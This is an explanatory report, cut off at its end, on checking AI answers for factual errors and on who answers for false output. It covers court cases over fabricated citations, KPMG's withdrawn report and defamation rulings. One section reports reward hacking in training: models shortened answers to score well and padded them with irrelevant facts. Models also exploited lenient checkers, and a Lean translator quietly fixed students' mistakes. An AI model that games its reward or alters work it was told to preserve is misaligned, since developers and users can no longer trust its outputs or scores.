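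Translation can even correct the mistake that the check should find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that the system misrepresented 22 of 117 incorrect steps but only 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean could not process the step as written, so the system corrected it, although it was instructed to preserve the student's meaning.

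*AIProver* (2026) tries to prevent such changes by having a model compare the English and Lean statements clause by clause, then look for conditions in the Lean version that are missing from the English. This should catch many errors, but it again relies on a language model's judgment.

Published results depend on the same comparison. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI released a Lean version of its proof that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. Anyone can run the proof through Lean. OpenAI says the proof establishes statements C and D of the official prize problem, but to confirm this, a reader must compare the Lean text with those statements.

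### Verification as a training reward

Developers can also reward a model during training for answers that pass a check. If this works, the model makes fewer errors, and users don't have to wait or pay for a separate check. But this also rewards answers that pass the check for the wrong reason.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tried this at Meta in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, using a version of VeriScore that they had sped up from two minutes per answer to under five seconds. When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the model wrote shorter answers, because an answer with a single correct claim earns a perfect score. When they also rewarded detail, the model padded answers with correct but irrelevant facts. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and added a long list of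 correct facts about immigration law.

Their final reward for a correctly formatted answer was

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·B

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The first term is 0.5 for an answer with a single correct claim and 0.86 for an answer with 18 correct claims out of 20. Because of the logarithm, each extra fact adds less to the score than the one before, so padding soon adds little. Over six test sets, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more supported facts without becoming less helpful.

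*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. An answer earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction with the retrieved pages and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no partial credit for adding safe but useless claims. In long answers from Qwen3-8B, this reduced the hallucination rate by 39%. The model's score on a test of general answer quality fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a graded reward based on VeriScore. The reward still does not penalize invented claims that the retrieved pages don't cover.

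A stronger checker reduces this kind of exploitation but does not end it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with a weaker checker, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and a stronger one, which agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker checker, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With the stronger one, the gap was smaller, but the model continued to gain credit that the panel would not have given.

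Lenient checkers seem especially risky. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared training with an exact checker and training with deliberately flawed ones. Training with a checker that erred towards acceptance lowered the model's true score in every repeat of the experiment, and the loss was statistically significant in most. This makes the earlier comparison of pipelines worrying, because every system in it accepted more than a third of false claims.

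Developers cannot tell from the training data alone how serious the problem is, because a wrongly accepted answer earns the same reward as a right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no method relying only on this data can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving correct answers. It proposes a correction that uses outside audits of some answers. Adding more checkers may not be a substitute for these audits. Many training methods compare several answers to the same question, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that a checker's errors tend to occur together within such a group.

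A checker used in training will probably catch fewer false claims afterward, because the model has learned what the checker accepts. If it caught 80% before training, the 82% in the 20-claim calculation would be too optimistic. A developer should therefore use a different checker for released answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues evaluated their model with the original VeriScore instead of their faster version, but they call this only partial evidence against overfitting, and the two versions share the same basic method.

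### What checking cannot reach

A pipeline will pass a false claim if the sources it checks contain the same error. Sources can also be circular. For example, a chatbot might invent a date, someone might publish the answer on a website, and a later search might return that website as evidence for the date. If several news sites repeat one press release, a program that counts pages will treat them as several confirmations. To avoid this, the checker would have to trace each claim to its origin, but pages often omit where their information came from.

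The basic design works poorly for contested claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists among FActScore's assumptions that whether a source supports a claim is beyond dispute and that sources do not conflict. For a claim about how minimum wages affect employment, a search can find studies on both sides, and the verdict may depend on which ones it returns. A pipeline can do better by checking an attributed version of the claim, such as whether a named study reported a particular effect. Huang and colleagues' benchmark includes an "inconclusive" label, which a system could use to tell readers that the evidence is divided.

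Checking claims one at a time also misses what the answer leaves out. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by including fewer facts. An answer about a medicine could describe its uses correctly, omit a dangerous interaction with another drug and still pass every check. Finding the omission would require a list of what a good answer should contain, perhaps from official guidance. Verification can also cause omissions, since a checker that wrongly rejects one true claim in ten may remove the warning about the interaction while leaving in the recommended dose.

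## Who is accountable for a false answer

Some answers will be wrong even after careful checking, and someone has to deal with the results. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a client. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. False statements also need to be corrected, since a person given a wrong date needs the right one more than an explanation. Whoever is accountable for a false answer therefore has to explain the error, correct it and bear its consequences.

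Suppose a town council's website lists a 28-day limit for tenants to appeal against a housing decision. The limit fell to 14 days last year, but nobody updated the page. A housing charity gives its advisers an AI assistant built on another company's model. When an adviser asks about the deadline, the assistant finds the old page and replies "You have 28 days to appeal". The adviser copies this into a letter, and the tenant appeals on day 20, too late for a hearing.

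Accountability for this sentence is different from three things that people often confuse with it:

- Causing the error. The council's page helped to cause it, but the council may never have heard of the assistant.
- Moral blame. The charity might have taken every reasonable precaution and still owe the tenant a correction.
- Legal liability. A court may or may not order someone to pay, and a company that settles a claim may pay without explaining anything.

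In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers confuse accountability with transparency and explainability. A company can be transparent without being accountable, for example by publishing its model's error rate but never correcting an answer.

### Could the model itself be accountable?

A model can give only limited help with explanation and correction. If the adviser asks where the 28 days came from, the model's answer is reliable only if the system kept a record of the pages it retrieved. The model can correct itself during a conversation, but it normally cannot reach other people who received the same answer, and it may repeat the error in the next conversation.

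A language model cannot bear consequences in any useful sense, because it has no money, licence or career to lose. A company can retrain or withdraw a model, but the company and its customers pay for that. An AI agent with its own bank account would pay compensation with money that a person or company provided.

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* argues that accountability requires more than the ability to act. A robot vacuum cleaner has a map of the flat and follows instructions, but it can't respond to moral reasons. Language models are a harder case because their output changes when a user gives them a moral reason. Even if that counted as moral agency, the tenant would still need a person or organisation to put things right.

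### One false sentence along the chain

| Link | Could they have known? | Cheapest way to prevent the error | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council (author of the source) | Yes, it applies the deadline | Update the page | Nothing from the answer |
| Developer of the model | Not about this deadline, but it knew that models repeat outdated pages | Train the model to mention a page's date | Income from use of the model |
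| Charity (deployer) | Yes, by testing the assistant on common deadlines | Give the assistant a current list | Advisers' time |
| Adviser | Yes, by looking up the rules | Check the deadline before sending the letter | A few minutes |
| Tenant (reader) | Probably not | Ask someone else | Free advice, but lost the hearing |

The council could have prevented the error most easily, with five minutes' work, but it had no particular reason to think about the assistant. The charity also relies on pages by many authors, and some of those pages will always be out of date.

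The charity is better placed to prevent this type of error. If its advisers send 300 letters a month that mention a deadline, and each check takes two minutes, the checks will take ten hours, while maintaining one list of deadlines might take an hour. The adviser's check is still useful because it could catch other mistakes, such as the assistant reading the wrong line of the list. The developer can't maintain a list of every council's deadlines, but it can improve how the model handles dates for all its customers at once.

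It seems fair to place most of the responsibility on those who benefited from the system and could easily have prevented the error. Here that is mainly the charity, which saved its advisers' time and could have supplied the list. If the model had invented the 28 days without any source, the council would have had no part in the error and the developer would have had a larger one.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

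Each of them also has an excuse. The adviser trusted the assistant, the charity trusted the developer, and the developer never saw the sentence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls this "mutual deflection", in which each party can blame the complexity of the system because none of them individually controls a particular output.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that complex learning systems create a "responsibility gap". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains, he held that the less people can control such technologies, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible. Applied to the false deadline, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

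1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing.
2. Nobody controlled the model's choice of this sentence.
3. Nobody could have known that the model would write it.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for it.

Blog of the APA (2023) describes the two conditions in premise 1 as the received view of moral responsibility in analytic philosophy.

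Premises 2 and 3 leave out the decisions that led to the sentence, though they may be true of the sentence itself. The developer released a model it knew would make errors, the charity used it without a list of deadlines, and the adviser chose not to look up the rules. People are responsible for a harm if they knew the general risk and had a reasonable way to reduce it. A caterer who leaves chicken in the sun, for example, is responsible when a guest falls ill, even though the caterer couldn't predict which guest it would be.

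Some errors will remain after everyone has taken reasonable care, as a defender of the gap can point out, and there may be nobody to blame for them. But premise 1 gives conditions for blame, and the duties to explain, correct and compensate do not all depend on blame. Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not blameworthy for the harm. Similarly, parents may pay for a window their child broke even if they supervised the child well.

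Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish at least four responsibility gaps: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Even if Matthias's argument succeeds, it mainly establishes a gap in culpability. Organisations can close the others by deciding in advance who will answer questions and fix errors. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that responsibility for a model's output is shared without being weakened, and that an institution bears part of it if it allows unverified output into consequential work.

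Part of the gap in explanation remains, since nobody can easily say why a model picked one particular token. But the tenant only needs to know which page the assistant used and whether anyone checked the deadline. If the charity kept records, it can tell her both.

### When the last person takes the blame

An organisation can avoid the responsibility gap by always blaming whoever approved the answer, but that can be just as unfair. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents in complex automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to EPIC's summary of Elish's idea, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

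The adviser could become one if the charity expects 60 letters a day because the assistant is fast, then disciplines the adviser when a letter is wrong. The charity would keep the savings while the adviser bore the risk. The same can happen to someone who reviews AI-written reports. The experts who built Huang and colleagues' fact-checking dataset needed about 25 minutes per claim, so a reviewer with half an hour for a 20-claim report could check only one claim that thoroughly.

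Reviewers can fairly be held accountable for missing an error only if they had enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to reject the text. Organisations often leave these conditions vague. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature calls for human oversight without stating who reviews the output, what evidence they use, and what power they have to overrule it.

### Fabricated citations in court

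Court filings are a good test of these ideas because a named person usually signs each one and anyone can look up the cases it cites. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side and the judge questioned whether the decisions existed, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

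Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations in filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

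Charlotin's quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. He attributes the fall largely to better models, but some of it may disappear as he finds more cases. His database held 1,455 cases on 17 May and grew by 879 over about the next six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, only about 700 of those 879 date from after 17 May, and the rest are older cases he added late.

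The total is also hard to use as a measure of how often AI misleads lawyers. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

#### How courts have reasoned

American courts mostly rely on an older rule, Rule 11, which applies whether or not a lawyer used AI. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that their legal claims rest on existing law or a legitimate argument for changing it. The judge in *Mata* held that a fake opinion is not existing law.

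In a 2026 dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations and invented quotations. Their lawyer admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations, and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The judge, Will (2026), wrote in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that using AI is not a problem if the lawyer verifies the output. But the duty to verify is "nondelegable", so a lawyer cannot meet it by relying on a paralegal or a program.

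In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa reports that the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the cases himself. He had also chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of the tool. The court did not penalize the firm, because the firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed training.

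The court was right not to make the paralegal a crumple zone. The lawyer wasn't one either, since he had chosen the tool and could have delayed the filing or read the cases. The decision to spare the firm is more debatable. It rewards firms for taking precautions, but a firm could respond by writing policies and running courses without checking whether anyone follows them.

Other courts have imposed a wide range of consequences:

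- Choe-Groves (2026), a judge sitting in Delaware's federal court, only warned a lawyer who had recognised how serious the error was.
- Another Delaware federal judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.
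- In *Mata*, the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.
- An Ohio judge held two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's' *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026).
- A judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as reported in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
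- Clients can pay too. In the *Ader* case, which American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes, the court made the defendants and their lawyers cover costs that the fake quotations had caused.

A lawyer's response to the discovery of an error often affected the outcome. Charlotin notes that the *Mata* judge punished the lawyers for "doubling down" as well as for the original mistake. The US Justice Department's misconduct office found that one of the department's lawyers had broken his duty of candour. According to Brinsa, he told a court that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not disclose that the errors came from AI. In effect, courts treat honest explanation and full correction as separate duties for lawyers.

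#### Could they have caught it?

Lawyers can rarely claim that a fake case was too hard to detect. Free Law Project, a non-profit, offers a free tool that looks up a citation and shows the case if it exists. Hicks points out that the tool does not show whether the case supports the argument. Checking that requires a careful reading, which is slower but part of a lawyer's job.

People without lawyers can use the same tool, but they may not know that they need it or be able to tell whether a real case still applies. They can also have their cases dismissed, as happened to a litigant in Maine listed in Charlotin's database, whom the court also ordered to pay costs. It seems fair for a court to ignore a fake case whoever cites it, but less fair to punish an untrained person as severely as a lawyer.

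A lawyer may rely on AI without setting out to use it. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The reference reportedly came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A lawyer should check a case wherever it came from, but the company that put the AI answer among the search results made the mistake easier to make.

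### Consultancy reports

Consultancies usually publish reports under the firm's name, so readers may not know who wrote or checked a particular claim. In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on companies' use of AI agents. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 references in June 2026. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

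Most of the references were therefore garbled versions of real ones. The claims attached to them were a more serious problem. GPTZero rated 12 of the 33 traceable sources as supporting the claims, seven as partly supporting them and 14 as not supporting them. For example, the report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the release did not mention AI.

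GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but four organisations described in KPMG's report confirmed them. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, the Swiss bank UBS, Transport for London, Switzerland's federal railway and Britain's health service told the Financial Times that the report had misdescribed their use of AI. KPMG removed the report and began an investigation. A spokesperson said the firm expects its people to follow guidelines that include human checks on content and sources.

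That statement directs attention to the staff. Whether this is fair depends on how much time they had and whether KPMG had assigned anyone to check the references. GPTZero, quoted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, suspects that no one checked them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed, so outsiders can't tell who failed to do what.

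Deloitte, another of the Big Four, gave the Australian government a refund (Page, 2026, *KPMG's AI report becomes an accidental demo of AI hallucinations*). A refund makes the firm bear some of the consequences and compensates the client, but it doesn't help other people who read the report and believed it.

### Records that make responsibility assignable

To find out what went wrong with the tenant's letter, the charity needs several records:

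| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the developer had changed the model since the charity tested it |
| Prompt and the charity's standing instructions | Whether the adviser asked about the right type of decision |
| Retrieved pages, with dates | Whether the model had seen the council's old page |
| Checks run and their results | Whether anything compared the deadline with the current rules |
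| Name of the approver and time of approval | Who sent the letter, and how long they had to review it |

Even a careful investigation could be misleading without a record of the model version. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers update models after release and deployers change the documents they retrieve from, so the system an investigator tests may not be the one that gave the answer. The developer knows what changed in the model, while the charity has the adviser's prompts and approvals. Their contract should therefore require each to keep its records and share them after an error.

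The judge in the Delaware case asked for much the same information. The lawyer had to state under oath who entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief, what instructions the paralegal received, which tools they used to verify citations, and whether the paralegal's edits reached the final version. He had to reconstruct this about six months after the filing. A log made at the time would have been easier to produce and harder to dispute.

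Some courts ask for certification in advance. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* imposed this requirement on a litigant who had filed false citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a court rule that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. A certificate identifies someone who is accountable for checking the citations, but it does not show that they checked them.

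Detailed logs put privacy at risk. A tenant's prompt may mention debts or illnesses, and Brinsa describes a Justice Department lawyer who uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform. An organisation should therefore limit who can read its logs and delete them after a set period, one long enough to give people a reasonable chance to discover an error.

### Correcting an error that has spread

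A correction has to fix the claim itself. Deleting the quotation marks in the Delaware brief made it look more accurate without making the legal argument any truer. Masnick (2026) reports another failed correction, in which lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with one containing more fake cases. A person who didn't rely on the same tool should check the new version against the original sources.

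The correction also has to reach the people who saw the error. The charity could use its logs to find every letter that gave the 28-day limit and contact tenants who still had time to appeal. To prevent the same error from recurring, it would also have to ask the council to update the page and block the assistant from using that page in the meantime. The letters that the *Mata* lawyers had to send to the judges are a small example of targeted correction.

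Public documents are harder to correct because nobody has a list of their readers. KPMG's report was online for more than seven months before GPTZero published its findings. Removing the report stops new readers from finding it on KPMG's site but does not warn people who saved or cited it. A notice at the old address listing the false claims would do more to warn them.

Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, uses the term "secondary hallucinations" for errors that spread when people and AI systems reuse a trusted firm's report, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. There are signs that this happened with a report on loyalty schemes by EY, another Big Four firm. An earlier investigation in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found the report already appearing elsewhere, and EY later withdrew it.

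Research papers contain so many false citations that writing to each author would be a huge task. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. Publishers could automatically check that references exist before they accept a paper, when errors are easiest to correct.

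### Is a "check important information" notice fair?

Many AI products display a short notice that the system can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The notice is accurate, and it is reasonable to ask users to check, because they often know how serious an error would be when the provider does not. For example, an adviser may know that someone could lose their home by missing a deadline, even though the model receives only a question about a date.

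But a notice that appears under every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. It has the same weakness as adding "probably" to every sentence. Checking everything would take up much of the time the product was meant to save. If Li and colleagues are right about the effect of accuracy on trust, people will pay least attention to the notice when errors are rare.

Terms of service can go further than a notice. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) observes that providers' terms place responsibility for output on users. If a model repeatedly defamed a public figure, its users would be liable under those terms, which the paper calls absurd. No user could have known about the pattern or stopped it.

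A notice can fairly shift some of the duty to check onto the user if the user can realistically check and the provider has already taken the easier precautions. For example, the assistant could write "this page is from 2023, so confirm the deadline with the council" and add a link, which identifies the doubtful claim and takes the user a minute to act on. It would be less fair for a provider to advertise the assistant as a replacement for legal research and then rely on small print when it fails.

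The notice also reaches only the person using the product. It appeared on the adviser's screen, but the tenant received a charity's letter with a firm date. The notice cannot make the tenant responsible for checking the deadline or relieve the charity of its duty to correct it.

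## When the law makes a provider answer for false output

No general law requires a language model's statements to be true. A person harmed by a false answer has to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as protecting reputations or keeping products safe. Each covers only some errors. For example, most would not help the tenant who lost her chance at a hearing because of the false 28-day deadline, even though her loss is real and the error was easy to prevent.

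### Defamation and personality rights

A defamation claim generally requires a false and damaging statement about an identifiable person or company, communicated to someone else. American law also requires some degree of fault. German law protects reputation through personality rights, which companies also have, and a court need not find fault to order someone to stop making a statement.

#### The Munich injunction

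AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above Google's ordinary search results. In January 2026, when someone typed the name of a Munich publisher into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). The resulting overview described the publisher as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and included advice on what to do. It also linked the publisher and one of its subsidiaries to firms with which they had no connection.

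The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. On 28 May the Regional Court Munich I granted an interim injunction. The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

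The case depended on whose statements these were. Germany's highest civil court had ruled that a search engine has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because no company can check every page it links to and the web would be unusable without search. The Munich judges found that this reasoning did not extend to the overviews:

- The overview answered the query in its own words and with its own structure, beginning with "Yes".
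- It made claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different company, and it did not mention the publishers.
- Only Google controls the AI and its algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the linked pages without contacting their authors.
- People can search the web perfectly well without AI summaries.

The overview was therefore Google's own statement. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

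Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a speaker is normally still liable even if listeners could have found out the truth. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

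The judges also objected to limiting Google's duty to obvious violations, because nobody would then have to stop repeating a claim that took some work to prove false. The publishers could not sue whoever wrote the linked pages, since those pages had never made the claims.

Because most of the factual claims were damaging, Google had to show that they were probably true. It cited complaints on customer review sites, but the judges did not accept anonymous reviews as enough and noted that Google had not shown that its AI checked them in any way. The publishers lost on the statement that they worked with a certain debt collection company, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and their sworn evidence did not address it. This branch of law does not cover false statements that harm no one's reputation.

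By the time of the hearing, Google's overviews had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. The judges still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not made a binding promise and could not rule out that its system would generate the old claims again.

Google said it would appeal and described the errors as "specific and narrow" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force, and no higher court appears to have ruled yet. The decision is an interim ruling by a regional court, so other German courts do not have to follow it. It also awards the publishers no damages, which would require fault under the same provision of German law.

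Four days later a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case. A perfume company had complained that AI Overviews used its trademarks to point people to cheaper "scent twins". According to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the judges regarded the overview as a search format, partly because it stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. Under trademark law, the question was whether Google had used the names in its own advertising, so the two rulings do not directly conflict. Together, though, they suggest that a provider is safer the more closely an answer follows its sources.

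#### American cases

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. A ChatGPT user researching a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had received a reply suggesting that Walters was embezzling from it, according to Brown and Hummel (2024), in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. Judge Tracie Cason let the case proceed in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial, on three grounds:

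1. A reasonable reader in the user's position would not have taken the reply as fact. The user was a journalist who had seen ChatGPT's warnings and soon established that the claim was untrue.
2. Walters had not shown fault. He had no evidence that OpenAI took less care than other developers. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.
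3. He had suffered no loss, and the law did not allow the court to presume one.

Cason rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent just because it released a product it knew would make mistakes. That makes fault hard to prove for a first error, because the company's staff don't see the sentence before the user does and so can't know that it is false.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) alleges that Google's AI products spread lies about him for nearly two years, including that he was a child rapist. Google replied that he had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss any of the suit. In the opinion published by Delaware Courts, she applied ordinary defamation precedents and a standard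 that favours the plaintiff at this stage, and left the new questions about AI for later.

Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model, and he says the chatbot's answers to him included this claim. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams would not reject the theory before the parties had exchanged evidence, because it was too early to rule out that an AI tool can understand its own programming. A chatbot's account of its own bias is weak evidence, however, because a model that can invent a crime can also invent that account, and repeated questions about bias make it more likely to do so.

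Fault could be easier to prove in a third case. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that AI Overviews output in May 2025 included the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain it. The television series *Black Bird* is about Keene's work informing on a suspected serial killer, so the error may come from mixing up the two men. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene says he complained within days and Google apologised privately, but an overview repeated the life sentence in June 2026. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case go ahead in September. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Google had not responded to it when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

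Like Walters, Keene must prove actual malice, but he can argue that Google knew the claim was false after he complained. Google may answer that knowing about one false overview doesn't amount to knowing about the next, because the model generates each one afresh. Complaining will achieve little if courts accept that answer. If they reject it, providers will need a way to stop their models from repeating a reported falsehood in different wording.

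#### The open question of platform immunity

American websites are rarely liable for what their users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A company loses this protection for information that it was even partly responsible for creating or developing. OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in the Walters case, and American courts have not settled whether it covers text that a model generates.

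The argument for immunity under Section 230 is strongest when a model retrieves pages and paraphrases them. The facts come from other people, and courts have protected automated tools that select or suggest content by neutral rules. Opponents argue that the provider's system wrote the sentence. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, the politicians who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI.

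The most likely dividing line is close to the one drawn in Munich. If Wikipedia had falsely reported that Keene was in prison, and an overview had repeated it accurately, Google could plausibly say that Wikipedia provided the information. Google would find that much harder to argue if the article contained no such claim. Such immunity would reward faithful summaries but also protect a provider that repeated an obviously unreliable page.

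None of this would help the tenant, because a wrong deadline is not a statement about anyone's character. The same is true of a wrong dose, a wrong tax rule or an invented scientific result.

### Statements to customers

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline refused applications made after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to another page on the site that gave this rule. Moffatt paid the full fare, applied afterwards and was turned down.

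In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in February 2024, a customer brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation. This required showing that the airline owed the customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and was made carelessly, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. The member found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had to take reasonable care that it was accurate.

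Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have followed the link. The tribunal member saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. The airline had to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and nothing in it suggests that the chatbot was a language model. But its reasoning does not depend on the technology, and it applies to ordinary errors about prices and rules that defamation law does not cover. The tenant's best claim would be of this type. Common-law courts can hold an adviser liable for careless advice, even free advice, if the adviser took responsibility for it and the client reasonably relied on it. She would sue the charity rather than the developer, because she had a relationship only with the charity.

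This route doesn't cover people who rely on a general chatbot for facts about someone else's business. If ChatGPT had given Moffatt the wrong rule, Air Canada would not have made the statement, and OpenAI could cite its terms of service and warnings. A court might also find it less reasonable to rely on a general chatbot than on the airline itself for information about the airline's fares.

### Product liability

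The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown it to be likely.

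Most false answers would still fall outside the directive, because it covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination are not in themselves grounds for a claim. The directive also doesn't list damage to reputation or the loss of a housing appeal among the harms it covers.

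The EU's new product liability directive might not cover a false answer, even one that injures someone. Its preamble says that information is not a product and that liability should not extend to the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question under the earlier directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that she had no claim under the directive, because the advice was not part of the printed newspaper as a physical object, and that object was not defective.

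A chatbot reply that gives a dangerously high dose could be seen either way. A provider would compare the reply with the newspaper's advice. An injured user would say that the software's function is to generate replies, so it is defective if it generates dangerous ones. The user's argument seems better, because a chatbot's text results from how the product works, unlike the text of an e-book, which an author chose. No court has yet had the chance to decide the point under the new directive.

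### Data protection

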